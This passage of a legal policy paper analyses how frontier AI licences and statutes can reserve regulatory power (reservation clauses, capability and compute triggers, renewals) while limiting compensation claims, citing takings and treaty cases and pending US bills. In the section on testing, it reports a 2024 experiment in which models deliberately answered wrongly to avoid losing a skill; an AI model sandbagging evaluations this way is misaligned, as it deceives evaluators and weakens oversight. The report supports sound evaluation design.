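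3. If some value remains, it weighs the three factors from the Grand Central Terminal case, one of which is the owner's reasonable investment-backed expectations.

A reservation clause helps mainly in the third step. How much it helps there is hard to predict because courts have interpreted the expectations factor inconsistently since it appeared in 1978 (Washburn, *"Reasonable Investment-Backed Expectations" as a Factor in Defining Property Interest*).

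The most worrying case for a drafter is *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, in which a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to disclose their products' ingredients. It is the only case Musser found in which a court invalidated a whole statute for taking trade secrets. One of the two majority judges applied the total wipeout rule, and the other weighed the three factors. Unlike the pesticide statute, the Massachusetts law provided no means of compensation.

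Most AI safety duties carry less of this risk, because a duty to run a test, secure a model or delay a release costs money but leaves the developer's secrets intact. A drafter can often avoid the problem by having developers send the details to the regulator in confidence and publish only a summary. The statute should still list the circumstances in which the regulator may disclose more, because an unqualified promise of secrecy would give developers the strong position Monsanto had from 1972 to 1978.

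### Reservation clauses already in use

Section 187 of the US Atomic Energy Act is one of the clearest models. It makes the terms of every licence "subject to amendment, revision, or modification" because of changes to the Act or rules made under it, so the holder of a reactor licence knows from the start that Congress and the regulator can alter its conditions.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then limited its own use of this power in its *backfit rule*, which governs orders to change existing plants. The 1988 version generally required the Commission to show that a change would bring a "substantial increase" in safety and that the benefit justified the cost. The Commission did not have to consider cost if the change was needed to ensure adequate protection of the public. An earlier version had not made this exception clear, and a federal court struck it down in 1987.

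The rule gave reactor owners some predictability without guaranteeing that their plants could stay as they were. An AI regulator could likewise analyse costs before ordering improvements, and skip the analysis when a model fell below a minimum level of safety. But once a regulator has adopted such a rule, a company may legitimately expect it to follow the procedure, so the exception for adequate protection has to be in the text from the start.

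Under American communications law, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) can grant a licence to use radio spectrum only after the applicant has "waived any claim to the use of any particular frequency" against the government's regulatory power on the ground of earlier use. The law also provides for the use of radio channels, "but not the ownership thereof". The FCC can modify a licence if it judges this to be in the public interest. It must normally give the holder at least thirty days to object, but it can shorten this period where safety is at stake.

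The FCC has sometimes arranged generous payments anyway. When it cleared satellite companies from part of their spectrum in 2020, it made the winners of the spectrum auction cover the companies' moving costs and pay them up to $9.7 billion more if they moved early. The payments bought speed and cooperation, which a regulator may want even when it owes no compensation.

In *Fredin v. Sweden* (1991), the European Court of Human Rights considered a permit that the authorities could revoke. The Fredins had held a permit to extract gravel on their land since 1963. A 1973 amendment to Sweden's nature conservation law allowed the authorities to revoke permits after ten years. The family invested substantially in the pit from 1980, and in 1984 the authorities ordered them to close it.

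The Court found no breach of the Fredins' property rights. They had made their investments seven years after the law changed, had received no assurance that they could continue, and had about three years to wind the business down, a period the authorities later extended. Sweden did breach the European Convention on Human Rights by giving the family no way to have a court review the revocation. A drafter who reserves a power to revoke AI licences should therefore also provide for an appeal to a court.

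*Global Telecom v. Canada* (2020) tested a similar power under an investment treaty. Canada had reserved some spectrum licences for new mobile operators, which could not sell them to the established companies for five years. Global Telecom, an Egyptian investor in one of the new operators, believed that such sales would be possible after that. In 2013 Canada announced a stricter transfer policy that made these sales much less likely.

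Canadian law let the minister "amend the terms and conditions of any licence", and transfers needed official approval. The tribunal rejected the claim that Canada had broken a legitimate expectation. For AI, the case suggests that a restriction with an end date doesn't promise freedom from restriction afterwards if the licence preserves the regulator's discretion. A licence term such as "The regulator may continue or replace this restriction when it ends" would be safer still.

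### Why permits are rarely property in the United States

An American company seeking compensation for a lost permit must first show that the permit was its property. Courts usually ask whether the company could sell the permit or use it to exclude others, and whether the government could revoke it. Most permits fail on at least one of these points.

Congress often settles in the statute whether a permit creates a property right. The Taylor Grazing Act of 1934 provides that a permit to graze cattle on federal land "shall not create any right, title, interest, or estate" in the land. In *United States v. Fuller* (1973), the Supreme Court held that when the government took part of a ranch, it did not have to pay for the value added by permits to graze nearby federal land.

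The federal fisheries statute is a closer model for AI, and it deals with compensation more directly than most statutes do. Under it, some holders have a right to a share of the catch, which can be worth a lot of money. The government may revoke, limit or modify that share "at any time" in accordance with the Act, and the holder has no right to compensation if it does.

American Pelagic, a fishing company, lost its claim for compensation even though Congress had all but singled it out. The company had refitted a large trawler to catch mackerel and herring and obtained the necessary permits, which Congress then cancelled. A trial court awarded it about $37 million, but an appeals court reversed the award in 2004 because neither the permits nor the ability to fish in federal waters was the company's property.

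This reasoning protects the state only against claims over the permit itself. A frontier developer would still own its data centre, trade secrets and model, and could base a claim on one of these. European human rights law treats the economic interests attached to a licence as possessions more readily than American law does, and many investment treaties list licences as protected investments. A clause stating that an AI licence is not property may therefore defeat an American takings claim over the licence but have little effect on whether a treaty tribunal can hear the case.

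### Contracts and the unmistakable surrender of power

Under American law, a contract does not take away the government's power to legislate unless it does so in unmistakable terms. The states in *Bowen v. Public Agencies Opposed to Social Security Entrapment* (1986) had signed agreements that let them withdraw their employees from the federal pension system. Congress abolished that right in 1983. The statute behind the agreements had reserved to Congress the "right to alter, amend, or repeal any provision", and the Supreme Court unanimously held that the states had lost no property.

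The savings banks in *Winstar* faced the same argument and won. Justice Souter explained in the lead opinion that the government's promise to bear the risk of a change in the accounting rules did not need the unmistakable wording, because the banks wanted money and were not trying to stop Congress from regulating. Justice Scalia and two others thought the wording requirement did apply but that the government's promise was clear enough to meet it.

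An AI licence that states only that "the regulator may amend these conditions" keeps the power to regulate but leaves open who pays. The drafter should also write that the licensee bears the cost of complying with the amended conditions.

A licence that allows for future rules only under a narrow list of statutes can also leave the government owing money. In 1981 two oil companies paid the US government about $156 million for the right to explore off North Carolina. Their leases were subject to existing rules and to future rules under certain named statutes. In 1990 Congress passed a new statute that delayed approval of their drilling plans. In *Mobil Oil v. United States* (2000) the Supreme Court held that the government had broken the leases, because the new statute was not one the companies had accepted, and had to return the money. An AI licence that reserves power only under the present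 AI statute would have the same defect if Congress passed a separate law on a subject such as automated AI research.

### What a reservation cannot excuse

A broad reservation does not protect a government that acts in bad faith or favours one company over another. In *ADC v. Hungary* (2006), Hungary had taken over the operation of Budapest airport terminals from foreign investors and argued that they had accepted the risk of legal change. The tribunal replied that an investor need not "accept whatever the host State decides to do to it", and awarded the investors about $76 million. If a regulator used its amendment power to keep a foreign model off the market while a domestic model with the same dangerous abilities stayed on sale, the reservation would probably not protect the government.

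A regulator's reasons should therefore relate to the purpose for which the statute reserves the power. A power to change the rules "at any time and for any reason" gives a tribunal no way to recognise a proper use of it, though it looks like stronger protection for the state than a power to change them "to reduce a risk of serious harm". The broader wording could also encourage officials to act without recording their reasons.

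American law also has a doctrine of *unconstitutional conditions*, under which the government may not require people to give up a constitutional right in exchange for a benefit. Monsanto argued that the statute violated this doctrine by requiring the company to give up its data to sell pesticides. The Supreme Court disagreed because Congress could regulate the sale of pesticides, and Monsanto had chosen to submit its data in return for registration. In a brief about the same statute, the Justice Department has argued more broadly that, without the statute, competitors could have freely copied an unpatented pesticide, so even the statute's limited protection improved Monsanto's position.

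The Court narrowed *Monsanto* in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), which concerned an order requiring farmers to give the government part of their raisin crop. It held that selling raisins was not a special benefit that the government could grant in exchange for property. Chief Justice Roberts distinguished *Monsanto* by noting that raisins are a healthy snack rather than a dangerous pesticide.

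Frontier AI could fall on either side. A regulator would compare a model that can find software flaws or assist with weapons to a pesticide, and add that disclosing safety information relates directly to the danger. A developer would answer that most people use the model to write letters and computer code, and that selling software is an ordinary business. The regulator's case is stronger if the licence covers only the most capable models. Musser notes that scholars disagree about how far the state is protected by not having promised secrecy, though making the terms clear from the start should at least lower the risk.

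Describing the licence as a permission with changeable conditions can also reduce constitutional objections, because the wording defines what the developer receives. A clause that requires developers to "waive all claims for compensation" invites those objections by making them give up the constitutional right itself. Arbitrators disagree about whether a company can sign away treaty protection in advance, so drafters should not depend on a waiver there either.

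### Does a reservation make investment more expensive?

Born argued in the Czech solar case that unpredictable rules make capital more expensive, and investors could raise the same objection to a reservation clause. The objection is strongest where the investment relies on a price that the state has fixed.

Suppose the imaginary $4 billion data centre earns $800 million a year, and a new rule would leave it half idle for nine months. The owner would lose half of nine months' earnings, or $300 million. If the chance of such a rule is 10% in any year, the expected loss is $30 million a year, or 0.75% of the investment. Investors would want a return about 0.75 percentage points higher, and nervous lenders might want more than that.

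If the state promised compensation instead, it would shift this risk from investors to taxpayers, who would face the same expected cost of $30 million a year. Some of the risk exists even without the clause, because parliament can usually change a statute whether or not it has reserved the power to do so. The clause adds to the risk mainly by letting a regulator act faster than parliament could.

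Some evidence suggests that investors accept such terms. The Supreme Court observed that Monsanto had expanded its research and kept submitting data after the less favourable 1978 terms took effect. American mobile companies bid about $81 billion in the 2021 auction of the spectrum the FCC had cleared, although the law denies them ownership and lets the FCC modify their licences. But neither example shows what the investors would have spent under better terms. Spectrum bidders also know that the FCC normally renews licences, whereas a new AI regulator would have no such record.

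A government can reduce the extra cost without promising compensation. It can limit the reserved power to safety rules, so that the clause does not make tax or electricity terms uncertain, and commit to giving written reasons and fair notice of any change. Investors then have fewer possible changes to allow for.

### The MONITOR Act

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026. The bill would create a licensing system requiring developers of advanced models to get approval before releasing them, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee testing by independent verification organisations and could block dangerous models.

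Requiring approval before release puts the state in a fairly strong position towards applicants. A developer that has trained a model but has no licence cannot easily claim that it expected one, unless officials promised it. Its position improves once it holds a licence, because the regulator has then made a decision about a named company and a specific model, and the company may sign contracts with customers relying on that decision. The summary by Hashim and colleagues covers the approval but not what the regulator could later do to a licence, which matters more for compensation.

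How well the scheme protected the government would depend on four points in the Act's wording. The Act should make every licence subject to later statutes and rules, as section 187 does. It should provide that a favourable report from a verification organisation does not bind the regulator, because developers may otherwise treat the report as an official assurance. It should state when the regulator may disclose a developer's information, and who pays if the regulator uses it to assess a competitor. It should also place the cost of changed conditions on the licence holder.

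The bill reportedly does not override stricter state laws, so a developer with a federal licence could not reasonably assume that California would add no requirements of its own. In a news release carried by Targeted News Service, Schiff's office described the bill's subject as the "most dangerous" AI development. This supports the comparison with pesticides, although a court would look at what the models can do.

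The two rival bills handle the power to change rules differently. Under the July version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, which Trahan has since revised, a new Under Secretary of Commerce has "narrow" power to make rules after public consultation. Rep. Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) lists three sets of rules to be made within 180 days, including minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks. A narrow power reassures companies, but it carries a risk like the one in *Mobil Oil*, because developers could argue that they had prepared only for changes on the listed subjects.

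The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democratic representatives and one Republican, includes a much more intrusive power. It would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" of their models. If Congress passed it, a developer could hardly claim afterwards that a limit on capability growth was unforeseeable. Hashim and colleagues criticise the draft because most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. The delay would help the state in one way, since developers who invested during those months would do so with notice of the new powers.

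The MONITOR Act is very unlikely to pass both houses before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and it will lapse if it doesn't. Schiff would then have to reintroduce it, and could settle the wording on existing licences when he does.

### A model clause

The following clause could go into an AI licence. The statute should grant the same powers, because a regulator cannot reserve more power in a licence than parliament has given it.

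> (1) The regulator may add, tighten or replace conditions of this licence at any time if it reasonably considers the change necessary to reduce a risk of serious harm from AI systems.
>
> (2) It may do so under any law then in force, and in response to risks or AI abilities unknown when the licence began.
>
> (3) It must give written reasons, treat comparable licensees alike, and allow as much time to comply as is safe.
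>
> (4) This licence is a permission and gives no right to unchanged conditions. The licensee bears the cost of meeting changed conditions. This does not affect any payment the law requires for the use or disclosure of trade secrets.

| Phrase | Reason for it |
|---|---|
| "add, tighten or replace" | "Amend" alone might leave room to argue that the regulator can adjust existing duties but not create new ones. |
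| "at any time" | The licensee cannot treat the period before a scheduled review as a guarantee of stable rules. |
| "reasonably considers the change necessary" | The regulator needs evidence but does not have to prove that harm will occur. |
| "serious harm from AI systems" | The limit keeps the clause away from tax and other commercial terms, which should reduce the extra return investors demand. |
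| "any law then in force" | This covers later statutes and avoids the gap in the *Mobil Oil* leases. |
| "risks or abilities unknown when the licence began" | A developer cannot argue that it accepted only the dangers that people were discussing when it applied. |
| "written reasons" | A record made at the time is the best answer to a charge of arbitrariness. Uruguay had little to show for its single presentation rule. |
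| "treat comparable licensees alike" | The duty restricts the regulator very little, because discrimination could cost the state money with or without the clause. |
| "as much time to comply as the danger permits" | The regulator can act at once in an emergency, but has to justify a short deadline when there is none. |
| "a permission and gives no right to unchanged conditions" | The words define what the developer receives, and do not ask it to waive a constitutional right. |
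| "bears the cost" | *Winstar* shows that a state can keep its power to regulate and still have agreed to pay for using it. |
| "any payment the law requires" | Without a route to compensation for trade secrets, a court might strike down the whole scheme, as happened to the Massachusetts tobacco law. |

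## Obligations that begin when a model reaches a set capability

The model clause lets a regulator tighten a licence at any time, but developers can't tell from it which changes to prepare for. With a capability trigger they can, because Parliament describes an ability that few or no models have and states what a developer must do once its model has it.

### Applying the law the company invested under

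Suppose a 2027 statute forbids developers from enlarging a model further once it can break into half of a set of test networks unaided. A company builds a data centre in 2028, and its model reaches that level in 2029. The restriction then applies without any change in the law, because the statute already contained it when the company invested.

A trigger can also help the state under a stabilisation clause. The contract for the imaginary data centre counts a new "official decision" as a change in law. If the duty begins only when the regulator issues an order, the operator may argue that the order is such a decision. The statute should therefore impose the duty directly once the model reaches the set capability, so that the regulator only has to record the test result.

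According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the Trump administration had not published its framework for testing models as of October 2026, so it was unclear which models the framework covered. A developer cannot plan for a threshold it has not seen, and if the government then blocks its model, the developer can complain of secrecy, which the *Saluka* tribunal listed among the things a foreign investor may expect a state to avoid.

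A statutory trigger also gives investors more consistent notice than political statements do. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, and that the federal government later opposed states' attempts to regulate such models. In a compensation dispute, the government could cite the 2023 advocacy as evidence that investors had been warned, while investors could cite the later opposition as a reason they did not expect regulation.

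Like a reservation clause, a trigger protects the state only against companies that invest after it becomes law. A regulator can also weaken a trigger by failing to enforce it. If three developers' models reach the capability level and the regulator does nothing, a fourth developer will argue that the regulator had abandoned the rule.

### Computing power as a trigger

Compute thresholds are popular because a developer knows roughly how much computation a training run will use before the run starts. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as having "high-impact capabilities", and so as posing systemic risk, unless its provider can show otherwise. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, roughly what 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips can do in three months at 40% of their peak speed. A Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation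 Act of 2025*, also uses a compute threshold to choose models for federal testing.

In August 2026, the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for US federal legislation. It would cover a developer that has started training a model intended to use at least 10^26 FLOP and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The spending test exempts small companies, but it would also exempt a start-up that spent $90 million, even if its model were among the best in the world.

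Any fixed FLOP threshold goes out of date. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that pace, an ability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need 10^25 in about 27 months, which is below the American threshold. A threshold can also become too low. As chips get cheaper, more companies can afford a training run of 10^25 FLOP, including companies whose models add nothing to the danger.

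Developers can also stay under the line on purpose, or cross it in ways that nobody counts:

- A developer can stop a run just short of the threshold.
- It can train a small model on the answers of a large one, which transfers much of the ability for little computation. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines partly deal with this by counting computation that a provider uses to generate training data.
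- It can let a finished model reason for longer over each task, which uses computation after training.
- It can combine several models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, argues that single models are a poor target for regulation because powerful systems now join several of them with other software and hardware.

The EU handles some of these problems by treating its compute threshold as a presumption of systemic risk. A provider whose model took more than 10^25 FLOP to train can argue that the model exceptionally poses no such risk. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. A developer whose model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP therefore cannot claim that the Act guaranteed it would not be designated.

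A rule could instead define the frontier relative to other models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier if it performs no more than a year behind the state of the art. That definition never needs updating. But if a law used it as a trigger, a company's duties would depend on its rivals' latest releases, so the company would have less warning than under a fixed numerical threshold.

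### Testing what the model can do

A test of ability measures something closer to the danger that worries the regulator, but it is harder to run. Test questions leak into training data, and once models answer nearly every question correctly, the test can no longer separate a dangerous model from a very dangerous one. A model can also gain ability after its test, because users find better instructions or connect it to new tools. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to list the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change.

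Low scores are also hard to interpret. In a 2024 experiment by Apollo Research, a safety organisation, models read in their instructions that a score above 50% in arithmetic would lead the developers to remove that skill. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and some other models then gave wrong answers on purpose. A developer also has a financial reason not to bring out its model's full ability if a high score would delay a release. The statute should require testers to make a serious effort to get the model's best performance, with the tools real users would have.

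Companies already use capability thresholds in their own safety policies, but they define them differently. According to *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Meta required safeguards only if a model had every capability needed for a threat scenario, while OpenAI or Anthropic might act if it had only some. One laboratory might therefore have to pause a model while another released a similar one. If a regulator enforced each company's own threshold, a foreign developer with a stricter policy could complain of discrimination. Applying the same test to all developers avoids this problem.

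Regulators can use the two methods together. Because computation is easy to measure, they can use it to decide which models need testing, then use the test results to decide which duties apply. ARI proposes a similar approach, in which the regulator would review the compute threshold on a fixed cycle and eventually adopt a workable definition based on capabilities.

### Who measures, and how much error to allow

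A developer knows its model best but has the most to lose from a high score. The three bills before Congress or in draft differ on who should evaluate models. Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use, while the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts rely on independent verification organisations. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's federal blueprint would make CAISI the government's main evaluator of frontier models.

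ARI would start with government examinations, because it sees no healthy market for independent verifiers yet. If a market develops, each developer would at first undergo two examinations in each risk area, one by the government and one by a verifier the developer chooses. Later, the developer would choose one verifier and the government would assign another. A marked difference between the two results would lead to a review. The second examiner makes it harder for a developer to benefit from choosing a lenient one.

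Even a good examiner depends on what the company discloses. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance and consider the top two not yet feasible. In their scheme, auditors can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level. A statute passed in 2027 would therefore have to allow for some error in audits.

The margin needed below the threshold depends partly on the number of test tasks. Suppose a duty should begin when a model can break into 50% of test networks, and the regulator counts any score of 45% or more as reaching that level. A model whose true rate is exactly 50% would score below 45% about one time in five with 40 networks, and about one time in fifty with 400. Both figures assume that results on different networks are independent. The test would be less reliable if the networks were very similar.

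The statute should state whether doubtful cases count as crossings, because that is a policy choice. Otherwise a developer whose model scores 47% will argue that it had not reached the published level and that the regulator changed the rule by applying a margin. The same doubt arises with training computation, which the Commission's guidelines let providers estimate to within 30%. A provider that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP may therefore have used more than 10^25.

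### The duty and its deadline

A developer's obligations should match the model's capability. An early trigger can require registration and more tests. Later ones can require stronger security, limits on who may use the model, and finally a halt to further training. Developers have foreseen most of these steps. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison of three companies' policies by the evaluation organisation METR, found that all three set conditions for halting development and deployment if their safeguards proved insufficient. A company with such a policy would struggle to claim that it could not have foreseen a statutory halt, though it could still object to the capability level that triggered it.

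The deadline should start from an event that the developer can observe. Under the AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities, or after it becomes known that the model will. ARI would give developers four business days to report a material change in how far AI automates their own research. Short deadlines for the more serious duties are easier to justify if the company has known about those duties for years and could prepare, for example by building security controls before its model needs them.

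Some of these tests must take place during training. ARI's definition of deployment includes a company's internal use, because a model can reach a dangerous level of capability before its public release. A duty that begins only at release would come too late.

### Who may change the trigger

The AI Act lets the European Commission update its threshold by *delegated act*, a binding measure adopted under authority from the EU legislature. The Commission may amend the 10^25 figure and add benchmarks to reflect better algorithms or more efficient hardware. It first consults experts from the member states. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then normally have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. The act takes effect sooner if both say early that they will not object.

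The delegation runs for five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. Either institution can revoke it at any time. The Commission can use it to change which models the law covers, but not the main duties. Still, every developer that has invested since the Act became law has had notice that the threshold might change. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update SB 53's definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

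ARI gives its regulator more power over the content of the duties, an approach it calls an "adaptable and rising floor". Each developer must publish a safety framework that meets minimum standards, which the regulator sets and periodically reviews. New standards may never allow lower safety margins than the previous ones. If one developer shows that a stronger measure works, the regulator can require it of all developers in the next cycle.

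ARI's statute would help the state in a compensation dispute because it would give investors notice of both the regulator's power to change the standards and the direction of the changes. In *Philip Morris v. Uruguay*, the tribunal had to infer from decades of tobacco policy that investors should expect stricter rules, which ARI's statute would make explicit. ARI adds that passing an examination never gives a developer immunity, a safe harbour or a presumption against liability, so a good result is a weak basis for a compensation claim.

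The design has two weaknesses. First, if a standard turns out to be useless, the regulator has to show that replacing it would not lower the safety margin, and people may disagree about how to measure the margin. Second, the standards change on a fixed cycle. ARI provides for temporary emergency orders between reviews, but a developer could argue that any lasting change must wait for the next review. Adding the words "at any time" from the model clause would prevent that argument.

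### Limits on how fast models improve

Most triggers depend on how capable a model is, but the SAFE AI Act could also make the speed of improvement matter. Its sponsors published an outline on 19 November 2026 and a discussion draft on 2 December. Under the Act, CAISI could require companies to "specify" and adhere to bounds on capabilities or on "inputs to the development of frontier models". CAISI could also require specified levels of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

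One purpose of such bounds would be pacing, which *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction may build AI above a specified capability level. The paper's proposals are tentative, and Lifland and colleagues hope that domestic limits would lead to international ones.

A limit on inputs might bar a developer from training a model with more than three times the computation of its last one. The regulator could check this fairly easily, but better algorithms could still increase capabilities. A limit on capabilities might allow a rise of no more than ten points a quarter on the network test. This is harder to check because it compares two uncertain scores. If each score is accurate to within five points, the difference is accurate only to within about seven, so a measured rise of ten points could be a true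 rise of anywhere from about three to seventeen.

The word "specify" suggests that companies might propose some of the limits themselves, and a company could hardly claim to be surprised by a limit it had proposed. But if CAISI accepts the proposed limit in a letter, the company may treat the letter as approval of that rate of growth, much as Crystallex relied on the letter about its permit. The letter should therefore state that CAISI may require a lower limit later.

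The draft's 18-month delay is another problem. Emergency halting orders would be available almost immediately, but if Congress passed the bill on 1 March 2027, most other measures would not start until around 1 September 2028. A developer could train several generations of models before then, and would have a reason to train the largest ones just before the start date. If the duty to register training runs took effect earlier, the regulator would at least know which models were being trained.

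### When a schedule reads like a promise

A detailed list of triggers can create the kind of expectation it is meant to prevent. Suppose the statute imposes duties at 20% and 50% on the network test. A developer whose model scores 35% has met every duty for its level and may have budgeted on that basis. If the regulator then demands the 50% duties early, the developer will argue that parliament had already decided what a 35% model must do.

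The arbitration cases give this argument some support. Solar investors read the review schedule in Spain's 2007 decree as a guarantee. The oil companies in *Mobil Oil* won partly because their leases listed the statutes under which the government could make new rules. Tribunals that insist on a specific commitment would probably not treat a general schedule as one. The risk is higher before tribunals that protect reliance on general laws. It is also higher when the schedule covers only a handful of developers, because the rules then look more like an assurance to a narrow group.

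People often use Germany's solar tariffs as a model for how to announce cuts. Each plant received a fixed price for twenty years from its start date, and the price offered to later plants fell on a published schedule. From 2009, the size of the fall also depended on how much new capacity was installed. Under the 2012 version, the price for new plants fell by 1% a month if annual installations were between 2,500 and 3,500 megawatts, and by up to 2.8% a month if they exceeded 7,500 megawatts. The price for a small rooftop plant fell from 43 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2009 to under 13 cents in January 2015.

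| | Germany | Spain |
|---|---|---|
| How the price fell | By a published formula, with some extra cuts by parliament | By a series of new laws, ending with the abolition of the scheme |
| Plants affected | New plants only | Existing plants as well |
| Known treaty claims | None over solar tariffs; some over offshore wind | About fifty, by Yu's count in late 2024 |

The formula explains only part of the difference. German solar owners kept the price they had relied on when they built, so they had little to claim for. Parliament also made cuts outside its own schedule in July and October 2010 and again in April 2012, but no treaty claim is known to have followed. Many German plants belonged to households and farmers, who had no treaty rights against their own state. Keeping the promised prices was also expensive. The surcharge on electricity bills that financed renewable power rose from about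 2 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to more than 6 cents in 2014.

An AI regulator cannot copy Germany's approach unchanged, because leaving existing models under the old rules would leave the dangerous ones in use. The schedule has to cover models already on the market, and the regulator has to tell their owners this from the start.

A formula can also adjust a rule too slowly. Czech law barred the regulator from lowering the price paid for power from new solar plants by more than 5% a year. When panels became much cheaper, investors rushed to build, and the state resorted to the levy that led to the *Antaris* arbitration. A statute that let an AI regulator lower a compute threshold by only a small percentage each year would have the same flaw.

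### Minimum, not maximum

The remedy is to state that the triggers set minimum duties. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" in a statement from her office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). But she is talking about the states' freedom to pass stronger laws. Developers need a separate warning that the federal regulator may go further too.

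The schedule could include this clause:

> (1) The duties in this schedule are minimum duties. The regulator may impose a stricter or earlier duty on any model, whether or not it has reached a trigger, if it reasonably considers this necessary to reduce a risk of serious harm.
>
> (2) The regulator may add risk areas, tests and triggers, and may lower a trigger. Changes apply to models already trained or released unless the regulator decides otherwise.
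>
> (3) If this schedule contains no trigger for an ability, that does not mean the regulator has accepted the risks of that ability.

Paragraph (2) matters because nobody can list every danger in advance. ARI's blueprint starts with five risk areas: biological, chemical and similar weapons; offensive cyber ability; automated AI research; harmful manipulation; and autonomy, which includes loss of human control. Regulators could add areas but could not summarily remove those in the statute. The regulator would also need emergency powers for sudden dangers that match no trigger.

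Investors value a schedule because it tells them what to expect, so the more freely the regulator uses the clause to depart from it, the less useful it is to them. If the regulator imposed the 50% duties on every model at 35%, tribunals might also begin to doubt its reasons for having a schedule. The regulator should normally follow the steps, and when a particular model needs stricter duties, it should explain why in writing. The developer then knows the likely course of regulation and has notice that it could be stricter.

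### A ladder with three steps

A hypothetical 2027 statute could combine these elements. The government would test each model on 400 networks and add five percentage points to its score to allow for error, so step 2 would begin at a measured score of 15% and step 3 at 45%.

| Step | Trigger | Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training has used 10^25 FLOP | Register the model. Submit it for testing each time its training computation doubles, after any new tools or further training, and before release | 14 days to register; tests at the stated points |
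| 2 | The model can break into 20% of the networks | Protect the model file against theft and limit staff access | 30 days |
| 3 | The model can break into 50% of the networks | Stop internal use, release and further training until the regulator approves | Immediately |

The duties add up, so a model that jumps from step 1 to step 3 must meet all of them. A developer starts a training run in 2028 that uses 10^24 FLOP a day:

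1. On day 10 the run reaches 10^25 FLOP, and the developer registers the model.
2. Tests on days 20 and 40 give scores of 8% and 11%. Neither starts a new duty.
3. On day 80 the model scores 17%. With the margin this is 22%, so step 2 begins, and the developer has until day 110 to tighten security.
4. On day 100 training ends at 10^26 FLOP.
5. On day 105 the developer gives the model tools for running code and lets its engineers use it. The statute requires a new test, but the developer skips it because the training computation has not changed.
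6. On day 130 the model takes its test before release and scores 58%.

The model has passed step 3, but nobody measured its score at the time. If the score rose steadily between the last two measurements, it reached 45% around day 114. That estimate is probably wrong, because the new tools may have raised the score all at once on day 105.

If the developer has missed no required test, the duty should begin on the day it learns the result. If it missed one, the law should presume that the model reached the step on the day that test was due, unless the developer proves otherwise. Had the statute said only that the duty begins "when a test shows" the ability, the developer would have gained 25 days of use by skipping a test. Had it said only "when the model has the ability", a developer that had taken every test on time could still be in breach without any way of knowing.

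Here the presumption puts the crossing on day 105. The developer can expect a penalty for 25 days of unlawful use, and it must stop at once. It might want compensation for the delayed release, particularly if it had already signed contracts with customers, but its claim would be weak because the halt, the test and the margin were all in the statute before it began training.

The claim would be stronger if the model had scored 38% and the regulator had halted it anyway under the minimum-duty clause. The state could point out that the developer knew of this power too. But it would have to show why a model seven points below the step needed the same treatment as one above it, for example because the lower-scoring model had broken into a type of network that hospitals use.

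## Sunset clauses, licence terms and scheduled reviews

Many lawmakers want AI rules to have an end date, because they doubt that rules written for the models of 2027 will suit those of 2035. Whether an end date helps the state depends on what ends. Four things in a frontier AI statute can expire:

- A permission, such as a two-year licence to sell a model. When it ends, the company has to stop.
- An exemption, such as a safe harbour. When it ends, the company has to follow the general rule.
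- A restriction, such as a duty to test. When it ends, the company is free of it.
- An emergency power, such as the power to halt a training run. When it ends, the regulator has only its ordinary powers.

When a permission or exemption expires, the rules tighten on a date the company already knew, so it has little ground for complaint. The expiry of a restriction or emergency power loosens the rules instead, and the state may then have to tighten them again at the expense of companies that invested in the meantime.

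### Short permissions

Suppose a regulator licenses a model for two years, and after eighteen months a new test shows that the model's safeguards are weaker than the regulator had thought. If the regulator revokes the licence, it takes back something it granted, so the developer may claim the income it expected for the last six months. If the regulator can safely wait until the licence expires, it can refuse to renew it instead. The developer will then have had everything the licence offered, and to claim compensation it would have to show that officials promised more.

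The regulator may also have less to prove when it refuses to renew a licence than when it revokes one. To revoke a licence, it normally has to show what has gone wrong, whereas a statute can require an applicant for renewal to show that its model is still safe enough. Under American administrative law, before a federal agency revokes most licences, it must also give the holder written notice of the facts and a chance to put matters right, unless the holder acted wilfully or public health or safety requires faster action.

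Under the same American provision, if the holder of a licence for a continuing activity applies for renewal in time, the licence does not expire until the agency decides. A slow agency could therefore leave a doubtful model on sale for months after the licence's end date. An AI statute should let the regulator suspend the model, or add conditions, while it considers the application.

Refusing to renew a licence is easier to defend than revoking one, but the state can still end up owing compensation. Mexico lost *Tecmed* over its refusal to renew a landfill permit, because the authorities had led the company to expect that it could stay until a new site was ready. Routine renewals could give an AI developer a similar argument, so each renewal letter should state that it creates no expectation of another renewal.

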